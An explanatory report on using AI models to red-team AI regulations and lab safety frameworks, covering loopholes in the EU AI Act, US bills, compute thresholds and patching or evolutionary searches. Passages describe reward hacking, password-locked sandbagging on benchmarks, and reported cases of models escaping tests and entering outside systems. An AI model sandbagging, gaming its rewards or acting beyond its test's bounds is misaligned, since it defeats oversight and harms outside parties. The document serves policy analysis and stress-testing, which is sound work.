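# Using AI adversaries to stress-test AI regulations and lab safety frameworks

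## What counts as a loophole, as overreach and as a stress test?

Governments and AI companies are writing rules for artificial intelligence, and some researchers want to test the drafts with AI adversaries. An AI adversary is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that plays a hostile reader. It looks for ways to obey the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, and for harmless conduct that the rule would cover by mistake. The method borrows from computer security, where companies pay people to break into their systems before criminals do. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from tax law and other fields unrelated to AI.

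Chrysler's PT Cruiser shows the kind of loophole a hostile reader looks for. In 2001, according to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*, US fuel economy rules required a manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 miles to the gallon, but its light trucks only 20.7. Chrysler built the PT Cruiser on the same platform as its Dodge Neon, a small car, but gave it a flat rear floor and removable back seats, which was enough for regulators to classify it as a truck. Its 27 miles to the gallon fell just short of the car standard but raised Chrysler's truck average, which made room for SUVs that managed 15. Chrysler complied with the rules, but they saved less fuel as a result. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites the PT Cruiser as a precedent for what AI companies might do, though it attributes the reclassification to the distance between the car's wheels.

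### Loopholes, overreach and avoision

A loophole is a way to comply with the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. The usual explanation for loopholes is that rules generalize, so they miss some cases they should cover and cover some they shouldn't. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. Its purpose is to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it allows some reckless sixteen-year-olds to drive and bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, read literally, keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and lets in a bear.

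The guide dog is a case of overreach, in which a rule covers conduct that its makers did not intend to burden. Overreach can also mean that a provision, such as a state law on a matter that the constitution leaves to the federal government, exceeds its maker's legal power.

Schauer notes in a footnote that someone who lets a guide dog in despite a "no dogs" sign seems to claim less authority than someone who extends the sign to bears. If judges and regulators lean the same way, they will make exceptions to an overreaching rule more readily than they will extend a rule to close a loophole, and the legislature may have to fix any loophole that drafters miss. Schauer cautions that this asymmetry depends on a particular view of which official mistakes are worse.

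Leo Katz, a legal scholar, calls this account the "mismatch theory" and thinks it is wrong. His blog post, *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, gives the example of observant Jews who hire a gentile to switch on a light on the Sabbath. They do not believe that God drafted the commandment badly, so sloppy wording cannot explain what they are doing. *A Theory of Loopholes* (Katz, 2010) compares legal rules to voting rules, since under any reasonable voting rule a person who controls the agenda can sometimes steer the result. *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic behind It* (Katz and Sandroni, 2023) proves formally that people can manipulate every reasonable legal system openly, without lying or breaking the law, and finds that rules against evasion have only limited success. If that is right, drafters can never close every loophole, and the sensible aim of a test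 is to find the most harmful ones early.

Conduct that makes use of a loophole has its own name. Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is legal, from evasion, which is not, and the Australian Institute of Criminology (1993) describes "avoision" as the grey area between the two. The word goes back at least to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Tax avoision* (1979), a collection of essays. Yew and colleagues brought it to AI regulation, where they use it as part of a taxonomy of possible dodges under the European Union's AI Act. To count as avoision on their definition, conduct has to meet three conditions:

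- it complies with the letter of the law;
- it runs against the law's intent;
- it is economically rational, meaning that it brings some tangible benefit compared with ordinary compliance, such as lower costs.

The PT Cruiser meets all three criteria. Regulators accepted its classification, the result worked against the aim of saving fuel, and Chrysler was open about its motive. A Chrysler spokesman told Automotive News in 2002, in a story quoted by The Autopian, that "the primary advantage is CAFE" (the corporate average fuel economy standard).

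The economic condition excludes most of the ways around a text that a clever reader can invent, because they cost more than obeying it. Under the AI Act, companies have a financial incentive to avoid the rules without breaking them. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some systems into compliance could cost up to €400,000, while fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. They concede that the act is too new for anyone to have documented much avoision under it, so their cases are mostly hypotheses with precedents from other industries.

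Whether avoision is also wrong is a separate question. Alexander's review of Katz's book, *Ill-Gotten Gains*, retells Katz's story of two rival actresses. Mildred wants Abigail to miss an audition. Threatening to reveal Abigail's affairs to her husband would be blackmail, so Mildred posts him a letter about them, timed to arrive during the audition, and tells Abigail that it is coming. Abigail stays home to intercept it. Katz holds that Mildred has escaped moral as well as legal guilt, and Alexander disagrees. A drafter doesn't need to settle this, because the gap in the rule is worth knowing about either way.

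### Laws, standards and company frameworks

An AI law binds because a legislature has passed it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk and on the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risk. The European Commission proposed it, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended and adopted it. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of it, an AI Office in Brussels helps police general-purpose models, and courts ultimately decide what it means. No court had yet interpreted it when Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025. A law is easiest to change before the final vote. Chilson (2024) recounts in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large AI models, lost its criminal penalties, its fees on developers and a power to impose new conditions before a model's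 release while it was still a draft. Chilson warns that a change after enactment can take years, though it can also happen sooner. The EU has already moved some of the AI Act's deadlines, and the calendar in jun.legal's *AI & legal tech* now puts the high-risk duties at December 2027 and August 2028.

A technical standard sets out in detail how to meet a general requirement. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft the text. National standards bodies then comment and vote, and the text can change until the last vote. A company that follows the finished standard earns a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it complies with the corresponding parts of the law unless someone shows otherwise. Companies and their assessors therefore do most of the day-to-day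 interpreting, subject to review by regulators and courts, and a gap in a standard can become a gap in the law. Yew and colleagues also recommend using the standards to close gaps in the act itself.

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. The company writes the document, runs many of the tests and usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a line. Unlike a bill, the text is never settled by a final vote, so the company can quickly close or open a loophole at any time. Legislators have tried to give such documents legal weight. SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to write a "safety and security protocol", and following it would have satisfied their duty to take reasonable care. The governor vetoed the bill,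 but it is still relevant to testers because developers would have drafted much of the detail of their own duty.

### Red teaming, from software to statutes

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) describes such teams as stress-testing technical systems for gaps and inventing crisis scenarios to expose weaknesses nobody had foreseen. AI companies adopted the practice from computer security. Their testers pose as malicious users and try to get a model to do what it should refuse.

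*The Coming AI Hackers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2021), defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. By this definition, the tax code can be hacked just as an operating system can. Like software, it takes in data (a year's financial information), applies a series of steps and produces a result (the amount owed). It also has bugs. The US tax law of 2017 raised the rates on children's unearned income, which happened to include benefits paid to children of dead service members, and some bereaved families received surprise bills for thousands of dollars.

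That error was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and in tax it is called a loophole. Schneier's example is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", in which technology companies moved profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. The flaw arose from the way several countries' laws fitted together, not from any single country's law. Schneier compares the tax attorneys and accountants who look for loopholes in the tax code to the "black-hat" researchers who look for vulnerabilities in software.

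Laws usually take longer to repair than software. A software firm can close a hole within days by sending out a patch. Tax authorities occasionally match that speed. When the 2017 law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, some people tried to pay their 2018 bills early, and the Internal Revenue Service ruled before the end of 2017 that this mostly would not work. But Congress took two years to repeal the error about death benefits, even though it was widely acknowledged as a mistake. Schneier proposed looking for loopholes earlier, by having a legislator, a watchdog or a newspaper run an AI over a bill and publish the loopholes before the vote. Tax scholars later proposed a tool like this, called Shelter Check.

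Judges make the comparison with software less exact. A computer executes code as written, but a court can read a text according to what its makers wanted to achieve, which is called purposive interpretation, and refuse to let a trick succeed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers in Germany who used language models to look for flaws in German law and who accept that "Courts absorb most exploits through interpretation." So whether a loophole exists depends partly on who reads the rule. For example, the PT Cruiser was a truck under the fuel economy rules, but CBS News reported that the Environmental Protection Agency still treated it as a car under the pollution rules.

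People can red team a bill without AI, as Chilson did with SB 1047. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had held a senior post at the US Federal Trade Commission, chose characters with a motive and asked what each could do with the text. They included a disgruntled employee, a company trying to slow a competitor, and an auditor who wants to satisfy the letter of the law and keep the client happy. The auditor is looking for a loophole. The two characters Chilson examined in detail, a prosecutor looking for a big case and an official determined to stop AI development, exploit overreach, which was Chilson's main worry about the bill. The exercise illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence that the flaws were real, because Chilson had opposed the bill from the start and no court ever ruled on Chilson's readings of it.

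### What the models bring, and how to score them

A language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, is a proxy for what the designers want, and a model can score well without doing what they want. Schneier's 2021 essay describes a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture and trained an AI by rewarding it for not hitting the bumper sensors. The AI learned to drive the vacuum backwards, because there were no sensors on the back.

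Reward hacking means scoring well on a measured goal in a way the designers did not intend, much like building a car with removable seats to exploit a loophole. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observe that regulations have a structure similar to that of reward functions, and ask whether a model that learns to hack rewards will also learn to find holes in regulations. If so, a model could become good at finding loopholes without anyone setting out to teach it law.

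Testers need to measure both recall and precision to judge how good an AI adversary is. Recall is the share of known flaws that the test finds. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Suppose lawyers have already listed ten loopholes in a draft, and a model returns twenty reports, six of which match different items on the list. Recall is six out of ten, or 60%. If only matches count as real, precision is six out of twenty, or 30%. Now suppose a lawyer checks the other fourteen reports and finds four real loopholes that were not on the list. Precision rises to 50%, even though the model's reports are the same. Published figures therefore mean little unless readers know who or what decided which flaws were real. In many studies, that is a judge model, a second language model that checks the reports.

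Either number is also easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A model that flags every sentence in a draft will miss very little, but reviewers will waste time on false alarms. Measuring recall requires a list of known flaws, which the drafter of a new rule does not have, so researchers measure it on old laws with famous loopholes or on texts in which they have planted some.

The case for testing rules this way depends on three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that models find flaws, which experiments with known loopholes can measure. The second is that the flaws are real, meaning that a regulator or court would allow the trick and someone would gain by using it. The third is that fixing the flaws improves the rule. Finding many real loopholes doesn't show this, because every patch is new text with its own effects.

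Fuel economy is a fair example. In 2006 the US government issued new standards that, by 2011, would tie a light truck's target to its footprint, the wheelbase multiplied by the width between the wheels. *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* (Mayne, 2006) reported that the PT Cruiser in its existing form would no longer count as a truck under the new rules. This closed a real loophole, a decade after the car had become a news story. But the new formula also set easier targets for vehicles with larger footprints, which gave manufacturers a reason to build them bigger. How much fuel the new rules saved depends in part on how many manufacturers did so.

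## Where do AI laws leave room for avoidance?

People have already found many flaws in AI laws without using AI, and a useful AI adversary should find at least those. Yew and colleagues sorted the ways a company could avoid the EU's AI Act into three tiers, by how much of the act the company escapes. The company can keep its product outside the act's scope and so have no duties under it. It can claim an exemption from some or all of the duties. Or it can accept that the act applies and aim for a category with lighter duties.

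Developers save money with each duty they avoid. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance adds as much as 17% to development costs, and the act's heavy fines give developers a reason to seek those savings within the letter of the law.

### Staying out of scope

The act applies mainly to "AI systems", which it defines as "machine-based" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Its recitals, the preamble explaining the European law's aims, add that autonomy means some independence from human involvement. A company could therefore give a person the final decision and argue that its system has no autonomy. For example, software that ranks job applicants might only advise a recruiter, who is free to ignore the ranking. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer. It may not make anyone safer, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice.

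The argument looks legally weak because the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would make little sense if having a human overseer exempted a system from the act. A version that relies on geography is harder to dismiss. The act covers foreign companies when people use their systems' output in the EU. A company could run its model elsewhere, show the output to an employee there and send only that employee's decision to the EU. The drafters partly anticipated this in a recital that extends the act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, in order to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". The company could still argue that it sent a human decision to the EU, not the system's output.

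Seed producers did something comparable when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

### Claiming an exemption

The act exempts AI that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could label product work as research, publish little of it and commercialize the results later. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Data or models might also leak unintentionally from the exempt project into products. The word "sole" limits the exemption, since a company can no longer rely on it after putting the same system on sale, but until then the company can build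 up patents and staff without the cost of complying with the act.

Open-source software also gets favorable treatment, because the EU expects it to help research and the wider economy. Open-source systems are exempt unless they fall under the act's high-risk, prohibited or disclosure rules, and open general-purpose models have fewer duties unless they pose systemic risk. Critics use the term "open-washing" for a company claiming these benefits while sharing little that others can use. The company might release a model that is too expensive for most competitors to run, or leave out the safety tools needed to deploy it lawfully in Europe.

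### Choosing a lighter category

Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in education, have heavier duties than providers of general-purpose models. A company could therefore market a tutoring product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools, even though its reach and effect on pupils might be the same.

Duties also depend on a company's role. The "provider", which develops a system and puts its name on it, has most of them, while a "deployer" that only uses the system has fewer. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so deployers have a reason to change the system's behavior through written instructions instead of further training, even if the result is the same.

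Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state explicitly, in an amendment or in technical standards, that adding a human or software veneer to a system does not take it out of scope. They also want standards to specify what a company must release to count as open source, and they want independent third parties to assess risk because companies now largely assess their own. Standards are attractive because amendments are slow, but a standard explains how to meet a duty and probably cannot determine whether a company has that duty.

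### Why companies can game compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. Regulators can check this number more easily than they can measure danger, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers can often reduce it without giving up much capability.

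Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four sets of loopholes in training-compute thresholds. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which adds capabilities with relatively little extra training. It can use an old model to teach a new one, for instance through distillation, in which the new model learns from the old one's outputs. It can enlarge a trained model instead of starting again. Or it can use compute when the model answers questions (inference), where it doesn't count toward a training threshold.

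Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and keeps it private. It then uses 10²⁴ operations to train a small model on the large one's answers, and releases the small model. If regulators count only the small model's own training, it is at a tenth of the EU threshold, although the company used 31 times as much compute to produce it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute the developer uses upstream of the final system, largely to close this loophole. On its own, that principle would not catch a company that distilled a competitor's model, because the competitor did the earlier training.

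Yew and colleagues point out that when training is spread over many devices, the total compute may be very hard to measure, which gives developers an excuse for not knowing that they crossed the threshold. They want standards for counting compute.

Under the AI Act, a model can also count as a systemic risk if benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. That gives developers a reason to pick benchmarks on which their models look ordinary. They could also train a model to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, unless the user supplies a password, which researchers have shown is possible with GPT-4 and Claude. Yew and colleagues compare sandbagging to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which cut a car's emissions only during tests. Those devices were illegal, so the comparison suggests that sandbagging may not be avoision.

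American lawmakers have closed some of these gaps and left others open. The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It went to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning and other substantial modifications toward the total, but it doesn't mention distillation. New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 replaced that wording with California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

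The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though they would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. New models trained just below the threshold could be more dangerous each year, and officials would have no power to lower it to cover them.

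### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Companies have had little reason to try many of these tricks so far, because the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers wanted to give businesses time to understand the standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished.

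The main changes that White & Case list don't alter the definition of an AI system, the research and open-source exemptions or the compute threshold, so those gaps remain. The omnibus does extend the AI Office's supervision to some systems from the makers of general-purpose models. That should make it easier to spot a school product presented as a general-purpose model, though it doesn't change which duties apply to the product.

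An amendment to the EU AI Act may open a new gap. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product. The act now says that a system which only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically qualify, as long as its failure would not endanger health or safety. White & Case tell clients that this "may provide justification for treating certain AI systems as not being high-risk". The legislature intended that result for harmless systems, but the change also gives the maker of a borderline system a reason to call it an assistant and play down what happens when it fails. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, which could limit such arguments.

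Another gap concerns models that are not yet on the market. Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has been able since August to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the AI Act focuses on products that companies place on the market or put into service, and legal experts disagree about whether those powers cover a model still in testing. The Commission says that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk begins with the model's large pre-training run.

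Better wording might settle that dispute, but it would not have helped with a failure Soares also describes. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The act required OpenAI to report this, but the Commission has acknowledged that the company didn't. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

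### The leaked Anthropic bill

A leak in October 2026 showed how quickly humans can critique a draft bill. On Friday, October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, published an analysis the next day. By Monday, Anthropic had promised to revise part of the text.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the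 draft with the FRONTIER Act and collected objections from lawyers and advocates. Anthropic first defended the bill's contents as "sensible policies" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, gave a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

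| Clause | What critics said would follow | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but need no license, and AI companies may pay them | They would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (Charlie Bullock, Institute for Law & AI) | It wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| To block a model, Commerce must persuade a federal court, which has to consider the harm of an order to the developer, users and the public | The draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone, so blocking one could become harder than it is now (Nathan Calvin, Encode) | The power needs a guard against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it |
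| Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | States could no longer make up for weak federal rules | The wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic will revise it |
| The government can act only above the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion | Serious dangers would fall below them | The numbers come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
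| Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe | Only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules as AI improves | Future proposals may deal with some remaining issues |

Only some of these objections identify loopholes. Anthropic said it would change the wording on state laws to match the intent of its own policy framework, so that text went further than its drafters wanted. The 50-person threshold was deliberate, and the critics wanted a stricter rule. An AI adversary without information about a draft's purpose can't distinguish loopholes from policy choices, and may report a policy choice as a mistake.

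In the argument about court orders, Cimino compared the procedure to the way courts deal with urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that dangerous AI models call for the same approach, with the legal argument afterwards. A reader has to know the workplace statute to make that objection.

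The critics were not neutral. Calvin is general counsel of an advocacy group, and several of the others had campaigned for tougher laws. Hashim did say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. The FRONTIER Act also has developers hire their own evaluators, though the government would license the evaluators and could revoke their licenses if models they approved turned out to be unsafe.

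### Flaws in the text and flaws in the institutions

Anyone who reads the draft closely can see some of these flaws. For example, the court's balancing test in Anthropic's bill is missing one half. The bill also gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but the 72 hours start when the assessment is complete, so a slow assessment delays the warning, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

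The FRONTIER Act contains textual flaws too. Several provisions refer to definitions by letter, but the Act numbers its definitions, so the references don't match any of them. The Act also counts the revenue and spending of a developer's "affiliates" together with the developer's own, but defines an affiliate as a company linked to another through an intermediary. Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, so a company could try to stay below the revenue threshold by putting its AI lab in one. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, but Congress could fix it with a few words.

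The Great American AI Act, an earlier version of the bill, shows how such reading can improve a draft. Its thresholds depended only on revenue, so a well-funded lab that sold nothing could train the most advanced models without having any duties under the law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post by an earlier critic of this gap, welcomes the fix in the FRONTIER Act, whose basic duties apply to anyone who crosses the compute threshold. But a developer has to publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits only if it has more than $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in AI spending, so a lab with no sales would still avoid both requirements. At least one reader has already used a model for this work. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes going through all 269 pages of the earlier draft in about a week with Fable, an Anthropic model.

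Other flaws depend on facts that no bill contains. Bullock's prediction about cheap audits is based on how firms compete for clients. A model might make the same prediction from what it learned in training, but it couldn't check whether enough good evaluators exist or what they would charge. A model given only the AI Act also couldn't discover that OpenAI had failed to file a report, or that the AI Office was short of experts.

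*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* identifies a flaw of this kind. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must write several sets of rules within 180 days. But it creates the post in one line of its definitions, with no authorized budget and no special power to hire experts. A model could detect the missing budget, but it would need other documents to assess how much that matters. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the earlier draft had authorized $100 million a year for an existing center to do similar work.

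The weak office could also keep another part of the bill from taking effect. The largest developers must hire a licensed evaluator within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one able to do the work. If the office never licenses anyone, that duty never begins. A model could find this dependency in the FRONTIER Act's text, but estimating how likely the failure is would require knowing how much Congress will spend on the office and whom the Commerce Department can recruit.

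## How does an AI adversary search a draft rule?

An AI adversary needs the text of a draft rule and an explanation of its purpose. The search can be as simple as a single request to a chatbot, or as elaborate as translating the rule into code and having a program work through the possible moves. The elaborate methods take more work to set up, and researchers have tried them mostly on tax law and simulated regulations.

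### One request, or many

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used single requests to look for tax schemes. Each request gave a model the text of the relevant US law, some facts about the taxpayer and a goal, and asked it to write out the steps of a scheme. In one case, a foreign person owned an asset with a cost of $100 for tax purposes and a market value of $20, and the goal was for an American taxpayer to claim the $80 loss. The researchers thought asking only for "a tax strategy" would be useless, since even a creative tax adviser needs to know the client's situation and aims.

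A similar request about the EU's AI Act might describe a company with a tutoring product and ask how it could sell in Europe without taking on the duties of a high-risk provider. But in the tax study, Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave the models a hint that a drafter couldn't give. Some of the legal sources ran to hundreds of pages, and the researchers cut them down to the portions that a known scheme relied on. Someone testing a new bill doesn't know where the loopholes are, so they would have to supply the whole bill and the laws it refers to, which makes the search harder.

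Asking a model for a scheme takes little effort, but checking whether the scheme works takes expert time. When a model proposed a scheme that differed from the known one, a tax expert had to do legal research to grade it. Even the 36 known schemes in the study took at least nine expert hours each to write up and verify. Many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, so at that rate the dataset alone would have cost over $324,000.

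The wording of the instructions also affects whether a model agrees to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory systems. Models often refused when told to "hack this system and find a loophole", but almost never refused when the instructions described the same rules and asked for a plan that would score as many points as possible.

A language model's answers vary by chance, so the next step up is to make the same request many times. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a certain loophole on each attempt, 60 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of finding the loophole at least once. If the chance is one in a thousand per attempt, 60 attempts give it only a 6% chance. Repetition therefore works well for collecting ideas that the model has fairly often, but it is a poor way to reach the rare ones.

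Liu and colleagues used this method with 60 attempts for each set of rules. Many of the answers repeat each other, and a tester needs to remove the duplicates before paying anyone to read them. They did this with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and dropped any strategy that scored above 0.9 against one they had already kept. The filter takes little compute, but it can keep two very different descriptions of one loophole, or drop a new loophole because its description resembles an old one.

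### Patching each find and trying again

Independent attempts keep returning to the same few ideas because each one starts from the same text. A patching loop changes the text after each successful strategy. The model proposes a strategy, and if it works, another model or a person writes a patch that would stop it. The tester adds the patch to the rule and asks the model again, and the model has to look for something else because the rule now prohibits the easy answer.

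Liu and colleagues wrote a scoring system for each simulation to measure whether a strategy worked. In a social media simulation, a strategy gained a point for every 1,000 views and lost 100 points if the platform suspended the account. The tested model received the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far. A second model read its plan, matched the plan to a fixed list of possible actions, worked out their effects and added up the points. The tested model never received the list of actions or their effects, so it couldn't try every combination. A plan that broke an earlier patch failed automatically. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the loop that trained the tested model on its scores by reinforcement learning, so both the model and the rules changed between rounds.

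For a new AI law, somebody would have to write the list of actions, their effects and the scoring system, or have experts judge each strategy. The loop is also slower than independent attempts because each round depends on the one before. If a false alarm gets through, the tester patches a hole that wasn't there, and every later round has to work around the patch. Patches also lengthen the rule. In one run of 100 rounds, the simulated rules on drug patents accumulated 58 of them.

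Here is an invented example of the loop. A legislature wants to see safety test results for the most capable models before the public can use them. It drafts a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute.

| Round | Text of the rule | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft: "A developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must report its safety tests before releasing it." | A company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Its subsidiary continues the training with another 9 × 10²⁵ and releases the result. Neither developer used more than 10²⁶. |
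| 2 | Patch: "The count includes all earlier training of the model, whoever carried it out." | The subsidiary now has to report. But so does a university that makes a small change to a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. |
| 3 | Patch: "A developer that did less than a tenth of the training is exempt." | The company uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the subsidiary adds 9 × 10²⁴. The total is over the threshold, but the subsidiary did less than 9% of the training, so nobody reports. |
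| 4 | Patch: "Companies under common ownership count as one developer." | The company stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and lets the model use far more computing power to answer each question. |

The attacks in rounds 1 and 3 both divide the work between related companies. The first patch changed how the rule counts operations but did not address ownership, so the same approach worked again as soon as the drafters added an exemption. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, many patches written by a model also blocked the visible form of a strategy but left the underlying mechanism in place.

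The university in round 2 is a case of overreach that the patch created. A model told to look only for loopholes would probably not report it, so a tester would also need to search for overreach after each patch. The attack in round 4 exposes a problem with the threshold, and counting training operations better would not stop it. The drafters would have to add another trigger for the duty, such as a test of what the model can do, or accept the gap.

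### Evolving a population of strategies

An evolutionary search keeps many strategies at once and combines the best ones. The version in SocioHack starts with a population of strategies from independent attempts and scores each one. It then picks two at random, favoring those with high scores, and asks a language model to merge them and alter the result. If the new strategy scores well enough, it replaces the weakest one in the population. After many rounds, the population should contain combinations that the model would be unlikely to write in one attempt.

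The method depends heavily on the score, because it keeps any strategy that raises the score, whether or not that strategy would work in real life. In SocioHack, the judge model rated the evolved strategies as more harmful than those from the patching loop. On the simulations of real regulations, it also rated them as much less feasible. Liu and colleagues suspect that the evolved strategies relied on made-up details about institutions.

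Researchers used evolutionary algorithms to search tax law before modern chatbots existed. In *Detecting tax evasion* (2016), which extended work they had published in 2015, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues evolved a population of tax schemes against a population of plans for choosing whom to audit. They had seen a similar arms race in real life. After the US tax authorities acted against a shelter called BOSS, promoters came up with a variant known as "Son of BOSS", which the new audit rules didn't detect.

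Their program, STEALTH, represents taxpayers and partnerships as a network of owners and assets. A scheme is a series of exchanges between them, such as a hotel for cash. The program checks whether each exchange is possible, updates who owns what and calculates the tax. An audit plan assigns points to suspicious events, and the points have to add up to one because auditors have limited time. To get a scheme's audit score, *s*, the program multiplies the points for each type of event by the number of times it occurs and adds up the results. If the scheme produces a deductible loss *d*, its fitness is

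*d* × (1 − *s*).

A scheme that creates a $100 loss with an audit score of 0.3 therefore has a fitness of 70. An audit plan's fitness is the negative of the scheme's, so it falls as the scheme's fitness rises.

Hemberg and colleagues tested whether the program could rediscover a known tax scheme called iBOB. In this scheme, Jones owns most of a partnership that owns most of a second partnership, which owns a hotel worth $200. If the second partnership sold the hotel, Jones would have a taxable gain of $79. To avoid this, a family trust that Jones controls first buys the first partnership's share in the second, paying with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honor. US partnership law lets the trust raise the hotel's recorded cost to match that price. When the second partnership then sells the hotel for $200, Jones has no taxable gain. Each step looks lawful on its own, but US courts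 can disallow a series of transactions whose only purpose is to avoid tax.

In the first experiment, no audit plan could assign points to iBOB. The program found the scheme in 34 of 100 runs, and it then spread through the population. In the second, the audit plans could detect iBOB and every other profitable scheme, so none of them spread. In the third, Hemberg and colleagues forced each audit plan to ignore one type of event. Schemes that used the ignored event spread quickly, the audit plans gradually adapted, and then schemes that used other events replaced them. They designed this experiment to produce such cycles, so it doesn't show that real taxpayers behave this way. But it suggests a use for the method with AI laws, where agencies such as the EU's AI Office can't inspect everything. A tester could evolve ways of avoiding a duty alongside the agency's inspection plans, and see which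 plans leave the most profitable gaps.

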